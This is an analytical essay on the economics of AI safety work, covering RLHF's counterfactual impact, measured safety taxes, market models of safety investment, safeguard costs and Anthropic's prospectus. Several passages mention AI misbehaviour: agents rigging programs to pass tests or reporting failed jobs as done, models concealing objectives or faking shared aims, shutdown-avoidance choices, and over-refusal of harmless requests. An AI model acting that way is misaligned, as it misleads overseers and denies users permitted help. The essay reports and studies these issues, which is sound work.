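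The effect of safety research depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose RLHF makes possible a product that raises investment in AI by 4 percent. If nobody else would have found the technique, the safety researchers are responsible for the extra investment indefinitely. If a product team would have built the same thing a year later, the researchers are responsible for only one year of it.

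#### Would something else have worked as well?

Christiano thought that imitating good demonstrations works nearly as well as RLHF. If so, RLHF adds little at a firm that already trains on demonstrations. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano pointed out that the underlying model had also become much stronger, and that ChatGPT let ordinary people talk to the model directly, which few had done before.

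Neither Christiano nor the critic had a comparison that isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had sold text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised examples, and then a successor trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen real but modest differences between them, though other participants noted that OpenAI might have changed the training data too. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, because he thought its erratic behaviour in early 2023 showed the commercial result of doing without RLHF. That argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

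#### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano expected that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic objected that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and that the only other developer with an RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The objection is fair. Evidence that product teams would have adopted RLHF anyway should come from a company that the safety researchers had not influenced.

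But if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, working on it early did less good as well as less harm. Another participant argued that if RLHF was inevitable, working on it achieved nothing either way. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and differently, matters. That is true of both safety and capability. He also conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked on models as weak as GPT-3, and that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. This concession weakens his case more than the argument about ChatGPT does, because it removes much of the advantage of having RLHF early.

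#### Days, weeks or months

The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, at least half of it because of RLHF. He put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the addition was 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that range once he saw how broadly the critic defined investment. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Never releasing ChatGPT might have delayed general AI by one to four weeks.

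The critic's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as effective as the average dollar at speeding up general AI, and he took into account the chance that ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google. All these figures are guesses by two well-informed people, not based on measurement. Even the higher estimate is only a few months, though a race would do separate harm if it made every developer less careful.

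For a developer deciding whether to fund an alignment team, the narrower question is whether the team would improve the developer's own product. OpenAI had a better product in January 2022 than it would have had without its alignment researchers, unless its product staff would have done the same work by then. Whether a rival would have found RLHF a year later may affect when powerful AI arrives, but it has little bearing on what OpenAI gained in the meantime.

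### Measurements on newer models

Recent studies mostly train models to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Many use reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of refusals. One version learned from short, fixed refusals and another from SafeChain, a dataset in which a model reasons at length before it refuses. They then measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful questions that received harmful answers.

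| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but also erased everything the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. For each point of harm removed, it lowered accuracy roughly half as much as the short refusals did. With another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test by 8 points and made harmful answers slightly more common.

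A more elaborate method yields much smaller losses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. Each training step computes a gradient, a list showing how to change every weight to improve at some goal. Call the gradient for safety g_s and the gradient for reasoning g_r. To find out whether they conflict, multiply their matching entries and add up the products, which gives the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩. If it is negative, a small step towards safety makes reasoning worse, and the method replaces g_s with

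g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

where ‖g_r‖² is the inner product of g_r with itself. Take a model with only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The model still moves towards safety through the second weight and no longer undoes its reasoning through the first. The correction is exact only for infinitely small steps. For real ones, Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining damage, and the limit rises with the square of the step size.

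The paper claims that its method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but its scores support a weaker claim. Across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points on average, the 7-billion model lost 0.7 and the 14-billion model gained 0.5. Average safety scores rose by 28 to 52 points. But a 671-billion model lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge, and the 7-billion model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, which would matter to a customer who bought it to write code.

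### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the training method. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), ordinary training on example refusals lowered one model's score on a mathematics test from 53.4 to 40.4. A different method, in which the model learns from its own answers to prompts that include a safety policy, left the same model at 54.2. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports an even wider spread: its method changed the average scores of two models by no more than 0.3 points, while a competing method cut another model's average from 63.6 to 34.0. A large drop measured with a crude method is therefore weak evidence of how much performance a skilled developer has to give up.

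Whether safety training appears to improve or degrade a model can depend on the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the loss relative to the model after its original training on text. Huang and colleagues use the model just before safety training. In their experiment, the SafeChain model scored 7 points below the reasoning model it was made from but almost 16 points above the model before reasoning training. Comparing only the first and last models would show a gain, although the gain came from reasoning training.

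Sun and colleagues' results have a related problem, because their training includes practice in mathematics and coding. Isolating the tax would require comparing their model with one that had the same practice but no safety training, but their tables use the original model instead. Without this practice, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.1 instead of 33.7 in coding and 90.6 instead of 93.1 in mathematics. The apparent absence of a tax is therefore partly due to the extra practice. A developer may not care, since it gets a safer model with similar scores, but it still has to pay for the chips and staff that the practice requires.

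Studies also differ in which abilities they measure. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that safety training of models that answer questions about images mainly hurt their performance on tasks that need several steps of reasoning and hardly affected simple questions. A study that tested only simple questions would have missed this harm.

Safety training can also make a model less useful without reducing its abilities, by making it refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. In PolicyAlign's comparison, ordinary refusal training reduced one model's rate of answering such requests from 94.4 to 81.6 percent. A mathematics test would not detect that drop, though a user such as a chemistry teacher would notice it. Safety training can also reduce these refusals. In *ReSI* (2026), two models answered 2 to 3 percentage points more of these harmless requests after safety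 training, and two others answered 2.8 points fewer.

The smallest losses from safety training nearly always come from researchers testing a method they invented, often against rival methods that they had less reason to tune. Huang and colleagues tested someone else's method, SafeChain, and found losses on all three of their tests, whereas the SafeChain paper had reported better reasoning on some tests. Many of the small differences may also be due to chance. ReSI's comparisons come from single training runs, and one of the mathematics tests that Huang's and Sun's teams used has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

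*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss of capability as inevitable by definition and finds that even good remedies leave a slight one. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must suffer. The second approach fits the 2026 results better. For most models in these studies, a good method brings the average loss close to the size of the measurement error, though particular skills can still suffer. We cannot tell from this research how much capability the largest developers' best models lose, because the developers do not publish versions without safety training.

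### Which safety research helps the product

The studies of refusals and the InstructGPT experiment are compatible because different kinds of safety research affect a product differently. Teaching a model to do what its user means improves nearly every answer, while teaching it to refuse help with weapons can at best leave the product unchanged for a customer who never asks for such help.

One common argument extends this distinction to the rest of safety research. A business that pays for an AI agent wants it to follow instructions, keep private data private and write code that works, rather than copy the expected answers into a program to make it pass its tests. Research on failures in these areas is worth money now, and such failures may be a bigger obstacle to selling agents than any lack of ability. Work on detecting a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, or on understanding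 what its weights represent, could be vital for preventing a catastrophe without improving the model's answers. A company that cared only about profit would rather spend the money making its model faster or cheaper.

One reply is that companies have already worked so hard on speed and performance that no easy gains remain. If so, a modest sum spent on alignment could bring in more than the same sum spent on performance, especially at a company that cannot afford the largest training runs. This is plausible for instruction-following but less so for research whose results users never see.

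A rough ordering, by how directly the research should improve what a user gets, would be:

| Research | Expected direct effect on the product |
|---|---|
| Following instructions and learning from human feedback | Large benefit for most users |
| Preventing faked test results and actions without permission | Large benefit where models act as agents |
| Resisting instructions planted by attackers | Benefit for agents that read web pages or email |
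| Refusing dangerous requests | No benefit for most users, and a loss if the model refuses too much |
| Interpretability and detecting deception | Little at first, perhaps more later |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | None for most users, and a loss for those with a legitimate need for it |

These are judgements about typical projects, and nobody has measured the spillover from each kind of research on a common scale. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides one data point for research on deception and power-seeking. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and about 1 percent of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. In multiple-choice scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, the share of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 percent. Average performance on seven capability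 tests fell by at most 4 points. The safety gain is large for such a simple change, but a customer would see only the small loss in capability.

Interpretability is an exception to the ordering. If researchers know which parts of a model matter for reasoning, they can leave those parts alone during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such method, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning. EvalSafetyGap reviews studies that have traced some refusals to particular components in particular models, but it warns against treating safety as a whole as a separable part. Interpretability research adds no new skill to a product, but it could reduce how much other safety work degrades it.

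Detecting deception may also become more useful to customers as they give agents longer tasks. An agent that reports a failed job as finished is deceiving its user, even if it has no larger plan. A detector designed to catch scheming models might also catch these false reports.

The top of the table has exceptions too, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow harmful ones better. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed the largest models to be respectful, the average toxicity score was 0.20 for InstructGPT and 0.23 for GPT-3. When they asked for toxic text, the scores were 0.40 and 0.29. RLHF had made the model follow instructions more closely, which most customers wanted, but its effect on safety depended on what the user asked for.

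The usual tests can hide this difference in agents. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) separates three requirements for a safe agent: accomplishing the task, staying within its authority, and resisting control by an attacker. A score based on whether a model refuses or complies mixes the first and third requirements and omits the second. But a company needs an agent to stay within its authority if it can delete customers' accounts. A developer that trains for refusals because they are easy to count may incur an alignment tax without gaining the kind of safety that would have helped it sell the agent.

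## Whether safety helps or hurts sales

A business that buys access to an AI model weighs the value of the model's work against the cost of its mistakes. For example, a hypothetical insurer's chatbot answers 100,000 customer questions a month, and each answer saves $2 of staff time. Two answers a month lead to a refund or a lawsuit, at an average cost of $5,000 each. A safer chatbot that halves these failures saves the insurer $5,000 a month. If it also refuses an extra 1 percent of questions, staff have to answer 1,000 more at a cost of $2,000, so the insurer would pay up to $3,000 a month more for the safer chatbot. If it refuses an extra 3 percent, the added staff time costs $6,000, which is more than the safer chatbot saves, so the insurer would keep the old one.

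Slow answers and missing features lower what buyers will pay, just as accidents do. Safety work can therefore raise or lower sales, depending on whose accidents it prevents and how much it interferes with ordinary use.

### One provider and several competing clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety a market would produce if one company provided an AI model and several competing firms built it into their services. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies, and an agency's chatbot might damage its reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy assumes that this harms the agency but not the provider.

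The companies act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI model.
2. Each client negotiates a fee for access with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and demand then sets their prices.

Every company seeks the highest profit and foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the problem backwards, starting with sales. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

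c = a + b/n^β

The variable n is the effective amount of safety data, meaning examples that train the AI model to avoid harmful errors. The constant a is the cost with perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents when there is hardly any safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The formula follows a pattern researchers have found in AI training, where errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of data.

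With the invented values a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the cost per unit is 0.40 with 4 effective examples, 0.30 with 16 and 0.25 with 64. Each fourfold increase in data halves the remaining cost of accidents. The 12 examples that take a client from 4 to 16 save 0.10 per unit, but the next 48 save only 0.05, so at some point more safety data costs more than it saves.

A client's own examples count in full because they fit its business. The provider's examples are less relevant, so N of them are worth N^ρ of the client's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is ½, 100 of the provider's examples are worth 10 of a client's, but every client benefits from the same 100.

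#### Why clients do more than suits their industry

Let λ be the cost of one of the client's own examples, and A the profit it gains when its unit cost falls by one. The client adds examples until the last one only just pays for itself, which gives a target of

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If A is 320 times λ, the target is 64^(2/3), or 16 examples. A client adds 11 examples of its own if its provider has already supplied the equivalent of 5, and 6 if its provider has supplied the equivalent of 10. The provider's safety work and the client's are therefore substitutes.

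Part of a client's gain from lower costs comes from its competitors. A travel agency with fewer accidents can afford to sell more trips, and some of its new customers would otherwise have gone to another agency. When five clients sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), 57 cents of each extra dollar of profit one of them earns comes out of its rivals' profits. If the five agencies chose their safety training together to maximise joint profit, they would ignore these transfers and aim for about 9 examples each instead of 16.

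Customers gain from the competition, however, because lower costs lead to lower prices. When their gains are included, the best target in this example is about 17, slightly more than the agencies choose. If the products were much more alike, at 0.8 on the same scale, the agencies would overshoot even the target that includes customers' gains. Adding competitors does not always make products safer, because each new rival also takes sales from the existing agencies, which then have less to gain from lower unit costs and invest less.

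#### Why the provider may do too little

The provider earns money from safety only through the access fee. It pays for safety training before negotiating with each client separately over that client's gain. Suppose the training costs 40 and is worth 10 to each of five clients. The total gain of 50 exceeds the cost, but if the provider can obtain only half of each client's gain, it collects 25 and does not do the training. The clients would be willing to pay more as a group, but no single client has a reason to pay for a benefit that the others would share.

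With ten such clients, the provider would collect 50 and go ahead. A provider with many clients may even train so much that the clients add nothing themselves.

When clients do add their own training, the provider's shortfall raises the cost of safety but doesn't make the final product less safe. In the table, five clients each aim for 16 effective examples, and the provider receives half of each gain through a flat subscription. Each example costs a client 1 and the provider ¼. N starts at 1 to represent the model's safety before any extra training.

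| | Provider maximises its own profit | Provider maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples (N) | 25 | 100 |
| Value to each client, in its own examples | 5 | 10 |
| Examples each client adds | 11 | 6 |
| Effective examples in each product | 16 | 16 |
| Total cost of the safety data | 61 | About 55 |

When a client cannot retrain the AI model, it has to rely on the provider, so the shortfall does affect safety. With the same invented values, the provider would use just over half as many examples as would be best for the companies and their customers together. That is still 13 percent more than would maximise the companies' joint profit, because each client fears losing sales to rivals that have the model and so pays more for access than the industry as a whole gains. Tsoy therefore concludes only that a provider may invest too little.

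The provider also invests less in safety when clients pay by the amount of text the AI model processes than when they pay a flat subscription, because a higher fee then raises the cost of each sale. Providers commonly charge business customers by usage, so Tsoy's result is a reason to expect these providers to invest less in safety than the subscription example suggests.

Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes the AI model less useful, since each company has already found its preferred balance between safety and usefulness. That assumption leaves out the performance lost in some safety training and the refusals and delays that buyers dislike.

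### The running cost of safeguards

Anthropic has measured the drawbacks of two generations of one safeguard, the classifier. A classifier is an additional AI model that blocks requests and answers on forbidden subjects, such as making chemical weapons. An AI system writes the classifiers' training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first practical version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the main model and raised the share of ordinary customer requests that were refused by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, and Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 percent.

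Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. The first check uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it takes very little extra computation. Only exchanges that the first check flags go to a larger classifier. Suppose the larger classifier adds 40 percent to the computation for an answer, the first check adds 0.5 percent, and 1 exchange in 100 needs both. The average extra computation is then 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9 percent. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the first check can flag many exchanges without causing the system to refuse many harmless requests.

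A rough calculation shows how much this could affect a developer's profit. Computing and infrastructure took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. If paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending, as Gan estimates, serving them cost at most about 15 percent of revenue. Screening every paid answer with the older system would then have cost up to 3.5 percent of revenue, or about $570 million in six months. At 1 percent extra computing, the cost falls to about $24 million, which a developer could cover with almost no price rise instead of a noticeable one.

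The fall in refusals is especially valuable for AI agents, which may send hundreds of requests to finish one job. If a job takes 200 requests and refusals are independent, a refusal rate of 0.38 percent would interrupt 53 percent of jobs, while a rate of 0.05 percent would interrupt 10 percent. In practice, refusals cluster in certain subjects, so most customers would see fewer interruptions and a biology company might see many more.

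Here safety research made safeguards cheaper, and a developer deciding whether to use a safeguard should count such savings as part of the research's return. But the figures come from Anthropic and cover only one kind of safeguard. OpenAI's newer monitoring of its own systems adds far more to its compute costs. Stronger models also need safeguards against more kinds of misuse, which can raise the total cost even as each safeguard becomes cheaper.

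Customers' complaints about newer Claude models suggest that this has happened with refusals. By September 2026, Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards it had introduced with its Mythos and Fable models because customers objected to how often the models refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The low average on ordinary requests to an older model evidently did not reassure customers whose work the new safeguards interrupted.

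### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic has long presented safety as good for business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, which he said value trust and reliability. The company makes much the same claim in the prospectus but admits that the returns are unclear.

The Indian Express reports that, according to the prospectus, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Those who were already customers a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. These figures are equally consistent with customers trusting Anthropic and with customers buying Claude because it writes good code.

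The prospectus also lists ways safety problems, and Anthropic's refusal to permit some uses, could cost it money. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company may discover a model's abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify it at considerable expense. This is an argument for spending more on tests before release. Fixing a fault found before release still costs money, but it doesn't interrupt customers who have already built the model into their work.

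In the most costly political dispute, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the label restricts defence contractors as well as military agencies. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

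The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The effect on sales to other customers could be larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whatever the courts decide.

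This dispute is weak evidence about the returns to safety research, because Anthropic could have done the same research and accepted the military's terms. But it shows that a buyer may see a limit as a defect when the limit protects other people from what the buyer wants to do.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would suit a company selling shares. Customers' behavior when a safeguard made a product harder to buy is better evidence.

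### What buyers have done

A safety measure limited who could use Fable 5, a Claude model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only when someone examines many requests together. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms that could not let another company store their confidential data could not adopt the model, and Microsoft restricted its use inside the company, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic reversed the policy less than three months later.

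Losing even a few large buyers would matter to Anthropic, because two business customers account for about a fifth of its revenue. The New Republic says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, the safeguard had put off one of them, although Microsoft's purchases for its own staff may be a small part of what it spends with Anthropic.

The replacement shows how commercial pressure can improve a safeguard. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's work with more than 100 customers on a system that looks for misuse while storing the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. If it works as intended, Anthropic can still detect misuse while buyers keep their privacy. The research would then make a strong model safer to sell and increase its sales, so the research and the model would be complements in profit.

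Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in stages from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping any of their data, so the company gave up its stored record of their requests before it had a substitute. Sales pressure therefore led to a better design, but it also weakened protection until that design was in place.

These buyers cared about safety in the sense of keeping their own data secure, but the safeguard was meant to protect other people from misuse by Anthropic's customers. A bank benefits directly from confidentiality but gains very little when Anthropic catches someone else's misuse. Amodei says that businesses value trust, and he is probably right about the kind of trust that protects the business.

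Anthropic had initially obscured when Fable 5's safeguards were active, and AI researchers objected, Fortune reported. A researcher who gets a weaker answer without knowing why may draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Hiding a safeguard can therefore do more commercial damage than the safeguard itself, and telling users about it takes almost no effort.

#### Sales figures

In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This was two months after the federal ban, so the dispute evidently did not drive businesses away in large numbers. Some may even have admired Anthropic's position. Ramp's figures show which companies pay for Claude but not why, and its customers are not a random sample of businesses.

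Price matters to these buyers. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for AI companies, and that some freely available models were as good. If buyers can switch easily, a developer can charge very little extra for safety unless buyers can see the benefit.

In Tsoy's analysis, competition among several providers lowers access fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, provided that switching costs clients something. If switching is free, price competition removes the provider's profit, and the provider leaves the market. The result is reassuring only for clients fairly well tied to one provider, perhaps because they have built their software around its model.

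Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year, but it grew more slowly than before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Fable's data retention rule, along with unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions a claim that customers use less AI in the summer. The retention rule was in force for most of the quarter, so it could have reduced sales, but the other changes happened at nearly the same time.

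In a better test, a developer would offer the same model with two sets of safeguards at different prices and record which one customers chose. The end of the retention rule comes close to this, because Fable 5 was sold first with the rule and then, to eligible customers, without it. Anthropic could compare how quickly regulated and unregulated businesses increased their spending before and after the change. That comparison would measure only the cost of one inconvenient safeguard, and finding out how much buyers value fewer accidents would need a separate test.

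### Will the profit motive supply enough safety?

People who expect the market to supply safety point out that unsafe products are expensive for developers, who face lawsuits and fines, lose customers, and may struggle to keep staff or investors after an accident. A large cybersecurity industry grew as break-ins became costly, and AI safety could grow the same way.

The argument works when a company bears much of the loss from a failure and failures are common enough for it to learn what protection is worth. Computer break-ins meet both conditions. The everyday errors in Tsoy's model are similar, because a travel agency pays for its chatbot's bad advice and can count how often it happens. Customers will pay to avoid such errors, so developers have good reason to work on them.

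#### Harm to other people

The argument that safety helps sales is weaker when the people harmed are not the customers. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had it produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The people in the images had not bought anything from xAI, so they could not take their business elsewhere. Some customers wanted the feature because it did what other chatbots refused to do, and xAI restricted it under pressure from regulators and the public.

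Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus barely covers risks to people other than investors. Securities law requires a company to warn potential investors, so the omission is weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities. But it does show the limits of relying on investors, because a harm matters to them as investors only if it could reduce the value of their shares.

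Tsoy also considers harm to consumers that fines do not cover. Including this harm usually strengthens the case for safety training, but can also weaken it. Safer AI lowers the client's costs, so the client sells more. If each sale still causes some harm that training cannot remove, total harm may rise. For example, a travel chatbot that makes fewer expensive errors could become so widely used that its remaining errors hurt more people than before. In that case, limiting how companies use the model would do more good than adding training data.

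#### Rare disasters

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $10 billion a year to society as a whole and at most $500 million a year to the developer. If the safeguard cost $2 billion a year, a developer that cared only about profit would turn it down.

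Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers charged riskier developers more. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, could cover. An insurer that covers only the first few billion dollars of damage has no reason to charge for the rest.

Customers have even less reason to pay for a lower risk of global disaster. One bank's choice of AI supplier hardly changes that risk, and the bank would suffer from a disaster whichever supplier it chose. Buyers also can't learn from experience, as they do with everyday errors, because a model that has never caused a disaster may be safe or may have avoided one by chance.

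#### Qualities buyers cannot see

Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a model they knew was safe and 80 for one they knew was unsafe, and making a model safe costs 15. Safety is then worth paying for, because it adds 20 to the price. But if buyers can't tell the difference and half the models are safe, they will pay about 90 for any of them. The developer of a safe model keeps 75 after safety costs, while the developer of an unsafe one keeps 90. Developers then have a reason to stop paying for safety, and once they have all stopped, buyers will pay only 80.

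A developer that expects to sell for many years can partly avoid this problem by protecting its reputation. Anthropic has a further reason to do so. According to The New Republic, it told investors in its prospectus that individuals who like Claude persuade their employers to adopt it, so it could lose business contracts over a fault that annoys individuals. But concern for reputation only discourages faults that people eventually notice. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the effects of regular AI use on mental health and cognitive development are not yet fully understood, so users have no good way to compare chatbots on those effects.

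Some qualities may be hard for even the developer to measure. Anthropic warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models follow their intended aims as the models get better at concealing their objectives, according to Nolan. A company that cannot measure this quality cannot credibly sell it. An independent test would help if it could measure what customers and developers currently cannot. In the invented market above, 5 of the 20-point difference remains after paying for safety, so a reliable test would be worth buying at any price below 5 per model.

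#### Liability and minimum standards

One remedy is to make developers pay for more of the harm. The effect depends on whether the law adds liability or only moves it from one company to another. In Tsoy's model, safety investment stays the same if a government transfers part of the clients' existing liability to the provider. The provider recovers the expected cost through higher access fees, and the provider and its clients together have the same incentive to prevent accidents as before.

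Companies change their behaviour when they become liable for harm that none of them paid for before. Each accident costs them more, which encourages safety training, but the business also becomes less profitable and sales fall, which discourages training. The incentive to train is stronger when training can prevent most accidents. If most would happen anyway, the extra liability mainly reduces how much companies use AI, and safety training may fall.

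With a minimum standard, regulators don't have to predict how companies will respond to fines. Tsoy finds that a perfectly enforced standard never reduces safety training by companies that stay in the market. But a very strict one can make the AI model unprofitable, so that clients stop using it or the provider withdraws. A government could instead pay for part of the safety training, which would raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers or the companies themselves would have to fund the subsidy.

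## When safety findings delay or permit a release

Developers as well as regulators set minimum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set release thresholds for themselves, and safety research helps them judge when a model meets those thresholds. If a test reveals a fault, the release is delayed, but a better training method or safeguard can fix the fault so that the company can sell the product.

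### The smaller of two levels

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the highest level of capability it has reached, from its safety range, the highest level it can handle safely. In *AI for AI safety*, he writes that a developer needs safety progress to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation to learn how dangerous each level is, and capability restraint, which means holding back development when safety requires it.

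Let C be the developer's capability and S the level it can handle safely. If the developer keeps to its release threshold, the best model it can sell has level

R = min(C, S)

With C = 10 and S = 8, the developer can sell a model of level 8. Raising capability to 12 adds nothing to sales, but raising S to 9 lets it sell a better model at once. The table gives R for four combinations.

| | S = 8 | S = 10 |
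|---|---|---|
| C = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C = 10 | 8 | 10 |

If each level brings in $100 million a year, safety research that raises safety (S) from 8 to 10 adds $200 million a year when capability (C) is at 10 and nothing when it is at 8. Safety and capability research are therefore complements. A company might lose interest in safety research when safety is already ahead of capability. With C = 6 and S = 8, for example, further safety research adds no sales until capability rises above 8.

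A developer that ignores the threshold sells at level 10 whatever S is. Safety research then adds nothing to sales in either row, and the complementarity disappears, although the research might still save money by preventing accidents. A developer can also lower its threshold, which permits a release just as research does but costs much less in the short run. The commercial value of safety research therefore depends on how firmly the developer keeps to its threshold.

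The developer has to estimate S because nobody can observe it directly. If a test lowers the estimate from 8 to 6, sales fall even though the model is no more dangerous than before. Better measurement can also permit a release without any change to the model. A cautious developer that estimates S to be between 6 and 10 will sell only up to level 6, the bottom of the range. If a more precise test narrows the range to between 7 and 9, the developer can sell up to level 7.

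In a comment on *AI for AI safety*, a reader accepted a single scale of capability as a reasonable simplification but found the safety range more doubtful, because safety depends on much besides capability. The objection matters for products because a model might be safe to sell for writing ordinary software but not for breaking into computers. If safeguards can block the second use, the developer can sell the model at full capability for writing software. A developer who relied on a single scale would hold back the whole model.

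### When a test is worth the delay

In a hypothetical example, a new model will earn $20 million a week, and the developer permanently loses that revenue for each week of delay. A final safety test takes one week and costs another $1 million. There is a 5 percent chance that the model has a fault that would cost the developer $1 billion after launch. The test detects such a fault 80 percent of the time, and repairing it takes four weeks. The test also raises a false alarm for 10 percent of sound models, and each false alarm takes a week to resolve.

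| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided: 5% × 80% × (1,000 − 80) | +36.8 |
| The test and a week of lost sales | −21.0 |
| False alarms: 95% × 10% × 20 | −1.9 |
| Net gain from testing | +13.9 |

The 80 in the first row is the four weeks of sales lost to the repair. Testing loses the developer money if the chance of a fault is below about 3 percent. It also loses the developer about $6 million if other people bear half of the billion-dollar loss.

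Most of the delay comes from waiting for the test to finish. If the developer runs the test alongside other launch work, only a fault or a false alarm delays the product, and the test prevents more delay than it causes, on average, whenever the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.4 percent. Research that makes tests faster, or lets developers run them earlier, therefore makes more tests worth running.

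In February 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Amodei ordered tests, even though competitors were hurrying out their own models and he was completing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

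Finding nothing did not by itself make that week of testing a waste. The tests' value depended on how likely a serious fault seemed beforehand, and on whether Anthropic would have released a dangerous model without them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The tests followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which then tied safety measures to levels of danger. If a model could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons, Anthropic had to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so immediately, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the release.

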